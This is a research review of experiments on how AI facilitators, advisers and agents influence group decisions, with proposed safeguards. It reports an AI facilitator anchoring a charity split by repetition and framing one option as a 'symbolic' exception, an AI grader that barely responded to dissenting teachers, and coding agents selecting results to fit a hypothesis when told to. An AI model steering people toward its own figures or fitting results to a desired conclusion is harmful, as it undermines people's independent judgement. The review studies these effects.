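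| Larger experiment, averages per round | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement before discussion (0–100) | 88.7 | 87.6 | 87.9 |
| Agreement after discussion (0–100) | 95.9 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Members' rating of feeling heard (1–5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality between members (variance in messages) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
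| Words from the three members | 134 | 128 | 132 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |

Neither facilitator detectably changed how closely members agreed. There was little room for improvement, because the median group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score. Participants still preferred the rounds with a facilitator.

The facilitators seemed to affect where the money went. Groups gave a charity called the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points less with the summarising facilitator. By a rough calculation, this cost the charity about $65 of the $6,281 that the larger experiment paid out.

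### From one member's figure to the group's

Parisi and colleagues think the facilitators changed how groups divided the money by repeating what members had said. One member proposes an unusual split, the facilitator restates it as exact figures, and those figures anchor the rest of the discussion.

One of the published discussions shows how this could happen. Three members, given animal names for anonymity, were dividing money between two animal charities and one that houses orphans. Bear had chosen 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator had chosen 50% for each animal charity and nothing for the orphans, but was happy to change. Badger also preferred the animal charities but gave no figures. The facilitator restated both splits, and Bear offered to go up to 50% for each animal charity. The facilitator then proposed Alligator's split to the whole group and asked the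 members who had not replied whether they agreed. Within a minute and a half, the facilitator had mentioned that split in five consecutive messages and all three members had accepted it.

The facilitator asked twice whether the orphans should get something. But the second time, it asked whether anyone wanted to make a case for a "smaller symbolic percentage", which made giving them money sound like an exception to a plan the group had already made.

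In a group without a facilitator, one member had also given nothing to one of the three charities. Another member said all three should get something, somebody suggested 50%, 30% and 20%, and the group settled on that. Two discussions can't show that the AI made the difference, especially as the groups had different members and different charities. People also restate each other's figures, as when a member of the group without AI typed out the final split so everyone could confirm it.

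A facilitator can also restate a member's position incorrectly. In another discussion, the facilitator offered three ready-made splits and then repeatedly averaged the members' figures. One member wanted 20% to go to a rainforest charity and said so again near the end, after a confusing message that listed the percentages in a different order. The facilitator recorded 40% and so proposed giving the charity 21%, when the correct average was 14%. The mistake probably did no harm because time ran out four seconds later, but in a longer meeting someone would have had to check the arithmetic.

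### How strong the evidence of steering is

The facilitators had no assigned leaning, so the experiment can show only that groups with a facilitator gave less to one charity than groups without one, and even that finding is somewhat uncertain.

The larger experiment had nine charities and two facilitators, which allowed 18 comparisons, and about one would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. The reported p-value for the Global Fund for Women is below 0.001, which would be hard to reach by chance even in 18 comparisons. But that value is correct only if the test treated each group as one data point, because a group's three members nearly agree by the end of a discussion. Parisi and colleagues report a standard t-test and mention no adjustment for agreement within groups or for the number of comparisons.

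Indirect evidence suggests that the test treated each person, rather than each group, as one observation. With about 75 groups discussing this charity under each condition, a shift of 3.8 points reaches p < 0.001 only if the standard deviation between groups is about 7 points or less. The published discussions suggest that groups varied more than that. One group settled on giving the charity 20%, while the members of another began with 40%, 45% and 60%.

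If the test did count individuals, and members' final answers had a correlation of 0.9, the design effect would be 2.8. A result that had only just reached p = 0.001 would then have a p-value of about 0.05, which is roughly the smallest p-value that 18 comparisons would produce by chance. The true p-values may have been much smaller than 0.001, so this doesn't show that the shifts were due to chance. But nobody should rely on them until someone repeats the analysis with groups as the unit.

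Both facilitators moved money in the same direction, but the two results are not independent, because Parisi and colleagues compared both with the same 75 or so groups that had no facilitator. If those groups happened to be unusually generous to the Global Fund for Women, both facilitators would appear to have reduced its share. The published comparison uses only the allocations after discussion. Every member had also divided the budget beforehand, so subtracting those first answers would show how much of the gap was there from the start.

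Parisi and colleagues also found that the facilitators shifted money most for the charities on which groups without AI disagreed most. This fits their explanation, because unusual proposals should be more common for those charities. But averages also differ more by chance when the figures behind them vary more, so the same pattern would appear even if the facilitators had no effect.

The anchoring explanation has another problem. Restating an unusual proposal should raise a charity's share in some groups and lower it in others, depending on who made the proposal. The average would fall across 75 groups only if most unusual proposals were low or the facilitator repeated low ones more often. The larger shift also came from the questioning facilitator, which is odd if anchoring was the cause, because restating proposals was mainly the other facilitator's job.

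Some of the shift may have come from informing the groups rather than steering them. The questioning facilitator most often stepped in when members had agreed without explaining why, and asked them to confirm their agreement or give a reason. In one of the groups without AI, a member objected that the women's charity was too vague about how it would spend the money. If a facilitator's questions brought out that objection more often, the charity would lose money because its critics had explained their reasons.

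A small change to the experiment would test the anchoring explanation directly. The facilitator could first restate one member's private split, chosen at random. If groups ended up closer to that split than to the other two, the restating would have steered them, even if the average amount given to each charity stayed the same.

### Feeling included and being included

Participants in the charity experiment mentioned inclusion 196 times when they explained why they preferred a facilitator, but participation was no more equal when they had one. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than the three people combined.

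It is unclear whether people felt more included during the discussion. Immediately after each round, they rated how far they felt "heard and understood", and the average was 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. A facilitator that thanks people by name and repeats their views may give them a good reason to cite when asked about their preference, without making them feel more heard at the time.

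Counting messages is also an imperfect measure of inclusion, because it ranks a member who sends five ignored messages above one who changes everyone's mind with a single message. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes how much members speak, how they feel and how much they influence the decision. It studied groups with unequal power in which some members held a minority view. When an AI generated counterarguments to the majority, minority members felt less isolated and were more satisfied. When an AI instead passed on their own messages, they contributed more but felt less safe and less satisfied, partly because the others discounted messages that seemed to come from a machine. Overall, 80% of the groups' decisions matched the senior members' preferences, and neither kind of AI noticeably changed this.

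Members can also take part more equally without feeling any different. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of groups with an AI facilitator, compared with 39% of groups without one. The AI addressed a particular person in about two-thirds of its messages, while human facilitators did so in a quarter of theirs. Yet members of the groups with an AI facilitator did not feel they had contributed more. Some appreciated being called on, but one felt "singled out".

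Much of the favourable evidence about AI facilitators comes from surveys. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews studies in which participants said the group had considered opposing arguments, or that they felt they had influenced the result. Those answers are useful, but a company that wants to know whether its facilitator helps quiet staff could also record what they want before each meeting and check whether decisions ever move towards it.

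### Choosing a job candidate

Córdova and colleagues rated three candidates for a university post as average, good or exceptional on each of ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but nobody could see all the facts, as in any hidden-profile task.

| Exceptional ratings visible to | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
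|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All three together | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Candidate B at first looked much stronger to Participant 2, who needed to learn three facts from the others before it was clear that A was better. Participant 1 preferred A from the start, but on incomplete evidence.

The shared and private facilitators worked the same way. After new messages arrived, an AI model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful they would be. These were a summary of the ratings mentioned so far, a nudge to somebody who had said little, and a devil's-advocate message arguing for a rival to the group's favourite. The facilitator sent the highest-scoring message if its score was above 70. Almost everyone received a summary, and the other two were less common.

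The facilitator was not given any of the ratings, but when it wrote to the whole group, its instructions listed which attributes each member knew about, so it could direct questions about mentorship to the right person. Its summaries also counted each candidate's exceptional ratings, which was the count the group needed to find the answer. A hospital's facilitator would rarely be told which member holds the missing fact, and even more rarely be given such a simple rule for combining the facts.

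### Better pooling or more agreement

Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups chose correctly, compared with 26 of 46 with either kind of facilitator. Because a correct decision required all three votes, some of that gain may reflect more agreement rather than better pooling of information. If agreement is the main reason, unanimous wrong decisions should also become more common. Córdova and colleagues do not list the number of unanimous wrong decisions, but readers can calculate it from the odds ratios reported for unanimity.

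| Number of groups, out of 46 | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

The biggest change was that far fewer groups remained divided. Both right and wrong unanimous decisions became more common, though wrong ones rose by less. Once a group agreed, it was about as likely to be right with AI as without it. If the facilitators had only made unanimity more common, and unanimous groups had still been right 65% of the time, 24 or 25 groups would have been right in each AI condition, close to the actual 26.

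Each AI condition had 14 or 15 additional unanimous groups, and the number of correct groups rose by 11. If the additional groups had picked a candidate at random, only about five would have been right, so the facilitators did not simply get people to agree on any candidate. However, some divided groups may already have had two members who favoured A and needed only the third vote. Comparing the number of individual votes for A in each condition would show how often this happened.

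Another analysis by Córdova and colleagues better shows how much pooling facts contributed. For each group, they worked out how many members could have identified A as the best candidate from their own facts and those mentioned in the chat. All three could have done so in 15 groups without a facilitator, 12 with private facilitators and 19 with a shared one.

If the groups with AI had succeeded as often as groups without AI that had the same number of well-informed members, they would have made about 15 correct decisions with private facilitators and 16 or 17 with a shared one. On this estimate, better pooling of information explains none of the gain from private facilitators, and one or two of the 11 extra correct decisions with a shared facilitator. The estimate is rough because some categories contain only a few groups. It also leaves out vague but useful remarks, such as a member saying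 that A is exceptional in three areas without naming them.

The groups that knew least did much better with AI. Among groups where at most one member could have identified A from the facts, 6 of 28 chose correctly without AI, compared with 25 of 56 with it. Luck probably accounts for some of the difference, because a group that agreed on a candidate at random would be right a third of the time. Other groups may have deferred to participant 1, who happened to have the strongest evidence for A.

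Córdova and colleagues suggest a more favorable explanation, that the private facilitators helped members take seriously the facts against their first choice. If so, the facilitators informed the decision by helping the group make better use of what it knew. The experiment cannot distinguish this from a greater willingness to settle.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* is a useful comparison because it scored each group by its majority's choice, so persuading the last dissenter could not improve the score. Groups of five chose one of three cities to host a sporting event. The AI facilitator got groups to mention about three more facts, out of a possible 30, but 23% of groups with the facilitator picked the best city, compared with 31% of groups without one. That difference could easily be due to chance.

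A lack of information was only part of the problem. If the groups without a facilitator had counted the good and bad points they had mentioned, 60% would have chosen the best city, but half of these evidently decided some other way. Every member's own facts favoured the same wrong city, and the groups' choices followed the facts about that city much more closely than the facts about the best one. In the hiring task, by contrast, at least one member of every group favoured the best candidate at the start.

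The two facilitators also worked differently. The one in the city experiment posted a message every 90 seconds, had no information about who held which kind of fact, and was not instructed to argue against the group's favourite. So the scoring rule may not be the only reason for the different results. But together, the experiments give little support to the idea that a group decides better just because a facilitator gets it to mention a few more facts.

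### When the AI has facts of its own

The facilitators in these experiments had no information about the options beyond what members told them. *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?* (Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues, 2025) studied an AI that had facts of its own to contribute. In the study, 81 teams of students did a hidden-profile task, meeting face to face to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Some teams had three people and no AI, while others could consult a chatbot called Alex, which ran on GPT-3.5, now a rather old model.

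In one version, three people worked with an AI called Alex that had all the information the three held between them and recommended the best candidate. In the other, two people worked with an Alex that had only the information a third person would have had, and it recommended a wrong candidate. Teams chose the best candidate 28% of the time without AI, 68% with the fully informed Alex, and 29% with the partly informed Alex.

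The success of the fully informed Alex could have come from its facts or from its recommendation, because both pointed to the same person. There is some evidence that the facts mattered. Of the 22 teams that got Alex to give them all its information, 18 chose the best candidate, compared with one of the six that did not. But the teams decided what to ask for, and those that asked for everything may have been more careful in other ways.

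Zercher and colleagues see a new imbalance in the teams that worked with the partly informed Alex. Human teams tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, since nobody else can confirm them. These teams discussed at length the facts that only Alex knew, asked Alex to repeat its information and questioned its answers more often, but this did not help them decide. They mostly chose someone a member had preferred before the discussion. All eight teams that chose correctly included a person who had favoured the best candidate from the start.

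Some of this distrust was deserved, because Alex's recommendation was wrong. But its facts were accurate, and a team that accepted them and ignored the recommendation could have found the best candidate. The wrong recommendation may have made the facts less believable. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two versions also differed in how much Alex knew and how many people were on the team. Testing an Alex that supplied facts without recommending anyone would help separate these explanations.

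An AI is most useful to a group when it has information that no member has, but that is also when members have the most trouble checking it. A facilitator that gets a member to share the same information avoids part of this problem, because the others can ask that person how they know it.

### Which remarks reach the summary

A facilitator that only summarises has fewer opportunities to influence a group, but it still has to leave things out. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions about ten public questions. The summaries tended to under-represent minority views, and the order of the opinions affected the result. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025), AI summaries of European Parliament debates gave too little space to people who spoke in the middle of a debate. Summarising in stages reduced this problem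 but made differences between parties easier to see. Some models covered left-of-centre speakers more completely than other speakers.

Both projects examined only the summaries, so they do not show whether reading one changed anyone's decision. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) provides closer evidence of an effect on readers, although it tested people reading alone. Their attitudes shifted towards the position on a public issue presented in an AI summary, and shifted further when the summary was at the top of the page than when it was in the middle. Members of a live meeting can point out that a summary has left out something they said, but someone who missed the meeting and reads only the summary has no way of knowing that the point was made.

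A summary is easier to correct when the group has a shared way of judging it. In the hiring task, a member who noticed a wrong count of exceptional ratings could correct it by pointing to the sheet. In the charity task, members had no shared standard for deciding whether 50% was too much, so the facilitator could make a figure the obvious choice just by repeating it.

The effect of a facilitator's questions also depends on the task, because they can inform a group only if its members still have something relevant to tell each other. The hiring task was designed to ensure this. Members of the charity groups all had the same descriptions, but they could still contribute reasons or personal experience. One member, for instance, had worked with rainforest charities at university and had not been impressed.

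Real meetings usually combine the two kinds of task. Suppose the hospital committee's AI facilitator asks whether anyone knows anything about the eye clinic's waiting list that isn't in the papers, and a nurse mentions the patients who could go blind. In this case the facilitator has informed the committee. Five minutes later, one member suggests giving the eye clinic 80% of the money, and the facilitator asks the other four whether they are comfortable with that. If they agree mainly because 80% is the only figure on the screen, the facilitator has steered them. Collecting all five members' figures before showing any of them would have been better.

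## Whether a group weakens or strengthens the AI's influence

Committee members can talk each other into or out of following an AI's recommendation, and experiments on people deciding alone cannot show which happens more often.

### Counting the votes

Suppose three people use the same AI tool and choose between two options by majority vote. Each votes for the option the tool suggests with probability 0.7, independently of the others. All three vote for it with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two do with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, since any of the three could be the one who doesn't. The group therefore chooses the suggested option with probability 0.784. If these probabilities are the same whichever option the tool suggests, the steering effect is 0.40 for one person and about 0.57 for the group.

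Now suppose each member has a separate tool, and a separate coin flip determines which option each tool favours. If the first member's tool favours A, that member votes for A with probability 0.7. The other members' tools are equally likely to favour A or B, so each of them votes for A with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5. If the first member votes for A, the group chooses A unless both of the others vote for B, so A wins with probability 0.75. If the first member votes for B, A wins only if both of the others vote for it, which has probability 0.25. The group therefore follows the first member's tool with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.60. The same is true of the other two tools, so each tool's steering effect is only 0.20.

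Group members defer to AI tools equally often whether they share one tool or use separate ones. But a shared tool influences every vote in the same direction, whereas separate tools often influence votes in opposite directions.

Majority voting amplifies an AI tool's leaning mainly when members would otherwise be divided. Suppose three members share a tool whose leaning changes each member's chance of choosing A by 30 percentage points. If each member's chance is 35% when the tool leans toward B and 65% when it leans toward A, the group's chance of choosing A rises from 28% to 72%, or 44 points. If most members like A anyway, and each member's chance rises from 65% to 95%, the group's chance rises from 72% to 99%, or only 27 points.

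Discussion makes votes depend on each other, which can make a group more or less likely to follow the AI. Suppose three people share a tool that each would follow 70% of the time alone, and their discussion always ends in agreement. If whoever speaks first persuades the others, the group also follows the tool 70% of the time. If a single doubter can always change everyone's mind, the group follows the tool only when nobody doubts it, which is 34% of the time. If a single supporter can always do so, the figure is 97%. In a real group, a doubter who knows something relevant should move the rate closer to 34%, and a general wish to finish quickly should move it closer to 97%.

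### Settling disagreements with the AI

An early experiment found that groups went along with an AI more often than individuals did. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Everyone saw a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that courts in several US states have used. Ninety-three people decided alone, and the others formed 92 groups that discussed each case by text and had to agree on an answer.

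Groups matched the AI's prediction in 73% of decisions, compared with 60% for individuals. Groups matched it more often than individuals both when it was right (76% against 63%) and when it was wrong (68% against 53%), so they were not detectably more accurate. The experiment did not vary the AI's prediction for a given defendant, so these figures do not measure how much the AI steered decisions. It also had no groups without AI, but in a pilot study, people who could not see the AI's predictions matched them only 42% of the time, so the groups' agreement with the AI was probably not just coincidence.

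In the chat logs, some groups that could not agree used the AI as a tiebreaker, which may be one reason for the difference. One participant said, "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine."

By a rough calculation, this could account for most of the gap. Of the groups, 49 had three members and 43 had two because someone had dropped out or stopped responding. If each member favoured the AI's answer 60% of the time, a majority of three would follow it 65% of the time. Two members would both favour it 36% of the time and disagree 48% of the time. If pairs settled their disagreements by coin flip, the groups overall would match the AI in about 63% of decisions. If pairs always settled them the AI's way, the figure would be 74%, very close to the actual result. This does not prove that pairs did so, but comparing them with the groups of three would be a good test.

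Groups that correctly overruled the AI were more confident in their answer than individuals who did the same. Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups accept the AI's answer when members hold weak, conflicting opinions, and reject it when somebody feels strongly that it is wrong. In an exploratory analysis, the 13 groups whose members' judgments of earlier cases had differed most matched the AI 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the other groups. Those 13 groups were no more accurate than the others, and they are too few to rely on.

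The exact figures are a poor guide to a modern committee with a conversational tool, because COMPAS gave its prediction without supporting reasons and the participants were online workers deciding about strangers. Using an AI's suggestion to break ties is a more general mechanism, because any group that has to agree may want a way to end an argument.

An AI with its own vote can create a majority as well as break a tie. In *Competent but Rigid*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023) formed ten committees of two English teachers and an AI to rank three student essays. Each member had an equal vote. A machine-learning model scored the essays, and a hidden researcher controlled when the AI spoke.

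In seven committees, one teacher initially agreed with the AI's ranking and the other did not. Five of the dissenters switched to the AI's ranking, and the other two moved closer to it. One dissenter said she doubted her decision when she saw that the AI's ranking matched her colleague's. Others said that their colleague's arguments had persuaded them. Zheng and colleagues had no committees without an AI, so they could not measure how often a teacher would have given way to the colleague alone.

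Nine of the ten committees adopted the ranking that the AI had first proposed, but most would have done so without any persuasion. Judging from the reported numbers, both teachers agreed with the AI from the start in one committee, and one of the two teachers did in seven others. The AI also had a vote, so its ranking already had a majority in those eight committees.

Teachers complained that the AI stated its position early and barely responded to theirs. It did give way in the tenth committee, where both teachers suggested a different ranking. An AI that never gave way would have an advantage in a vote, because it would need only one of the two people to agree with it. If each independently had a 50% chance of agreeing, its option would win 75% of the time.

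### When several members are AI agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied how many members of a 24-member group were AI agents. In each of 40 rounds, members were paired at random and each wrote a one-sentence description of the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's description and earned more the closer the two were in meaning. People knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group. The researchers measured consensus by how similar all the descriptions were in the last round.

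| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Chen and colleagues identify three patterns, depending on the share of agents in the group. When there were only a few agents, they adapted to the people and helped them agree. When a third or half of the members were agents, people and agents favored different descriptions and consensus was weaker. When three-quarters were agents, consensus was strong again, but the group mostly adopted the agents' descriptions. The group with three agents settled on descriptions with words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical".

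The agents all ran on the same model, described the shape in similar ways from the start, and changed their descriptions less than people did in the early rounds. People said they were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it, but more willing if it was close to what the whole group was writing. An agent's description could therefore become more attractive just because other agents were writing something similar. People in the group with 18 agents agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did, so a strong consensus does not mean that members endorse it.

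When agents made up a third of the group, Chen and colleagues gave them a score of 60.7% for their influence on the group's final words. The score measures who used those words soon after they first appeared. It adjusts for the number of agents, so 50% would mean that the average agent and the average person contributed equally. At 60.7%, the average agent used the words in that early period about one and a half times as often as the average person. Without the adjustment, the eight agents' share would be roughly 44%, still more than a third. On a similar measure of the ideas behind the descriptions, the agents scored only about 36%, so people had more influence over what the group thought the shape looked like.

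To test whether more persistent agents would have more influence, the researchers kept the share of agents at a third and instructed them to stick to their own descriptions. Consensus fell by a further 9.6%, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, more than doubled. This ratio would also rise if the agents contributed fewer of the surviving words. Telling agents to imitate their partners left consensus about as strong but reduced the agents' relative influence on ideas. Persistent agents may therefore do more to prevent a group from agreeing than to persuade it.

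These results are less certain than the small p-values suggest. The number of participants implies only one group per condition, so the study can't show how much two groups with the same share of agents would have differed. The three regimes could partly reflect which five groups happened to form. The task also rewarded people for matching one another and gave them no reason to prefer a rabbit to a triangle. Members of a hospital committee have other reasons to choose a project, so one who joins the majority may be giving up a good argument.

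People can also respond to an AI's manner without realising that it is an AI. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, put 905 people into three-member groups for a ten-minute text discussion. Some groups included one or two AI agents, and 266 participants had only AI teammates. The agents had either a supportive persona, which encouraged teammates and looked for agreement, or a contrarian one, which questioned and challenged them. Nobody knew that a teammate might be an AI, and people were poor at detecting one.

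The contrarian agents reduced psychological safety, which is people's sense that they can speak up without others embarrassing or punishing them. They also lowered the quality of discussion, as judged by outside raters. The supportive agents improved the discussion without affecting psychological safety. These effects remained after Yan and colleagues accounted for how well each person could tell humans from AIs.

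A contrarian agent may protect a group from hasty agreement, but if it makes people reluctant to speak, it may also silence the member whose doubts would have stopped the group from following a bad recommendation. The experiment cannot show whether this happens, because it varied the agents' manner rather than which option they favoured, and people gave their final answers alone. Jin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this experiment, found that similar personas had little effect on people's final choices in a moral dilemma.

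### What agreement is worth

Several AI tools that agree can be more persuasive than one, even for a person working alone. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to make 50 predictions each, about people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. Each person gave a first answer, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. The AIs were decision trees, simple models that sort cases through a series of questions, and each was right 70% of the time. The language model GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions.

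In the income and dating tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one, but having five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The number of advisers mattered less than whether they agreed. The table shows how often people switched to the advisers' majority view after initially disagreeing with it.

| Advisers' opinions | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
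| 3 to 0 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 to 1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 to 0 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 to 1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 to 2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

With three advisers, a single dissenter roughly halved how often people switched answers. This helped people keep correct answers when the majority was wrong. In the income task, people who started with the right answer kept it 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, but 60% of the time when one adviser supported them. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone made no detectable difference to how often people followed them.

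Switching more often for a unanimous panel makes sense if its members make independent mistakes. Three such advisers, each right 70% of the time, would all be right in 34.3% of cases and all be wrong in 2.7%, so when they agreed, they would be right 93% of the time. When they split two to one, the majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser.

But if the three advisers always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds nothing, and a unanimous answer is right only 70% of the time. A person who sees three matching answers cannot tell how independent the advisers are. Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers were trained on the same data, so they probably shared some mistakes. The experiment also did not randomly assign how much the advisers agreed, so they may have agreed more often on easier cases.

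### The same model in many teams

Matching answers are also a problem when different teams use the same model. Suppose ten committees each choose between two equally good projects, and each has a 0.784 chance of following its tool, as in the three-member calculation. If each tool favors a project independently and at random, there is about an 11% chance that at least eight committees will choose the same project. If all ten tools favor the same project, the chance is about 63%.

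If several committees consult the same model, their agreement could mostly reflect that model's leaning, even though they have different members and may never have spoken to each other. A health ministry that sees eight out of ten of them fund eye clinics might reasonably conclude from their agreement that eye clinics are the better investment, and then recommend them to everyone else.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* cites earlier evidence that heavy reliance on the same underlying model, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture, can produce correlated errors and decisions. It also cites an experiment in which ChatGPT made individual people's stories more creative but the stories as a whole less varied. Procter & Gamble employees wrote more uniform proposals with GPT-4, a result closer to what happens in real teams.

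However, the main finding of *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* seems to be evidence against this. The paper concludes that Codex matched the methodological diversity of a sample of 20 human teams and that Claude Code exceeded it. Each agent made 20 separate attempts to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code produced 1,058 statistical estimates and Codex 359, compared with 342 from the human teams.

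This can be true even if teams that use the same agent make correlated decisions, partly because the number of analyses is a poor guide to how much they differ. The researchers compared pairs of analyses across 174 possible choices of method. In a typical pair from Codex, 70% of the choices made in either analysis were made in both. The figure was about 45% for pairs from human teams and pairs from Claude Code. By this measure, Codex's analyses were less varied than those of the human teams, and Claude Code's were about as varied.

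Much of the variety can also occur within a single attempt. Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per attempt, many of them checks on a main analysis. Twenty teams could each receive dozens of different checks and still base their recommendations on the same main analysis. The largest set of identical analyses contained 18 for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, but only three for the human teams.

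Agents can also vary in most of their choices but tend to make the same choice on an important question. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's attempts and 5% of Codex's. Reports from twenty hospitals could likewise differ in their charts and statistical methods but all use the same measure of waiting times, the one that decides the vote. Such tendencies can be very consistent, as in the analyst experiment, where Claude Code's own preferences were the same in 91% of runs.

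Shared choices do no harm when they leave the conclusion unchanged, as may have happened with the immigration question. The agents' estimates were mostly close to those of the human teams. Two of Claude Code's 20 attempts and three of Codex's supported the hypothesis, as did eight of the 72 human teams.

But an agent can also draw the same conclusion from different analyses because of how it interprets them. When the researchers told the agents to select the defensible results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's estimates barely changed, yet 18 of its 20 attempts now supported the hypothesis, compared with only five of Codex's. If many teams gave Claude Code an instruction like this, their conclusions would mostly agree even if their analyses varied widely.

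These agents worked without people, so the experiment does not show what human teams would have done with their results. A direct test would give 40 teams the same problem, with half using one model and half using a mixture of models. Researchers would then compare how often two teams in the same half made the same final recommendation. Counting the analyses the teams tried would not answer the question.

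## Safeguards that have been tested

If committees used different AI models, they would be less likely to share a mistake, but each committee's tool would still have a leaning. Researchers have tried several ways to weaken a leaning's effect on decisions, but they have tested only two of these on groups, and neither test assigned the AI's leaning at random. Nobody appears to have measured how much any safeguard reduces the steering effect in a group.

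| Safeguard | What it addresses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions on request | Suggested focus areas | Groups, but no randomised comparison with unrequested suggestions | Less help early on |
| Opinions before the AI's | Recommendations and anchors | Individuals only | Time, and possibly stubbornness |
| AI dissent | Pressure to agree | Groups | More to read and answer |
| Labels and warnings | One-sided advice | Individuals only | May weaken good advice too |
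| Both sides | Selective facts | Proposed, with indirect evidence from individuals | More effort |
| Decisions reserved for people | Choices the AI makes early | Proposed only | Time, and the AI's help |

### Suggestions on request

A tool that responds only when asked gives a team time to make its own list first, so its suggestions are more likely to add to the members' ideas than to replace them. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) studied this in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, with teams listing the possible benefits and harms of a planned AI product and remedies for the harms.

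The researchers used five workshops with 28 people to help design the tool. An early version posted its own ideas every five to seven minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The researchers then changed it to give short hints when asked. In ten more workshops with 54 people, they compared teams that had the final version with teams that had no AI. Fewer than 25% of the final ideas came directly from the AI.

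Six of these teams assessed a chatbot companion. The three with AI produced 242 benefits, harms and remedies, compared with 163 for the three without. If the 25% limit applies to these teams, people wrote at least 181 of the 242 themselves, so the AI seems to have added to their ideas. But with only three teams in each group, the teams with AI may just have had more productive members.

The teams' preference for asking also doesn't show that asking protected them. Govers and colleagues did not randomly assign teams to the two versions of the tool, which differed in other ways, such as the length of the suggestions. The final tool was still slanted, mostly suggesting harms from what the AI product might do badly, while people thought more about long-term effects on society. Teams also tended to ask for help when they were stuck or short of time, and one participant said that time pressure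 made people "less critical of what the tool said". A tool that waits to be asked may therefore protect teams better at the start of a meeting than at the end.

### Opinions before the AI's

One safeguard is to have people form an opinion before they hear the AI's, so that they can compare the two. In the farm experiment, the steering effect was about 0.54 when the analyst spoke first and 0.77 when the AI agent did, but the experiment did not randomize who spoke first, so other factors may explain the difference.

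The experiment in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* randomised whether trainee teachers made their own judgement before or after seeing an AI's recommendation. Each worked alone, choosing teaching plans and giving reasons for them. Those who made their own judgement first were less likely to repeat the AI's recommendation when it was misleading. The benefit was concentrated in cases where the AI was wrong.

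In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judging legal cases were more accurate if they gave a verdict before seeing an AI's wrong assessment than if they gave it afterwards. This shows that seeing a wrong assessment made verdicts less accurate. Because the early verdicts came from people who had not yet seen the assessment, the comparison doesn't show that giving a verdict first protects people from a wrong assessment they see later.

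A related safeguard is to read the source material before the AI's summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products as they read an AI summary and customer reviews, with the order assigned at random. The summary had more influence when people read it first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. A hospital committee could read both clinics' proposals before the AI's summary of them, but it would lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

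No experiment seems to have tested either order on groups. Members of the charity groups all divided the money privately before their discussion, so there was no comparison group. A safeguard may also reduce steering less for a committee than for its individual members. Suppose three members share a tool and vote independently, and stating an opinion first reduces the tool's steering effect on each member from 0.77 to 0.54. Each member then follows the tool 77% of the time, and the majority follows it 87% of the time. The steering effect on the committee is 0.73, almost as high as the effect on one member without the safeguard.

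Early opinions can also be wrong. In the task of choosing a host city, every member's own facts favoured the wrong city, and writing down a preference might have made it harder to abandon. Members could instead write down what they know and which criteria they want to use. They could then compare these notes with the AI's advice without having committed to an option, but nobody seems to have tested this.

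### AI dissent

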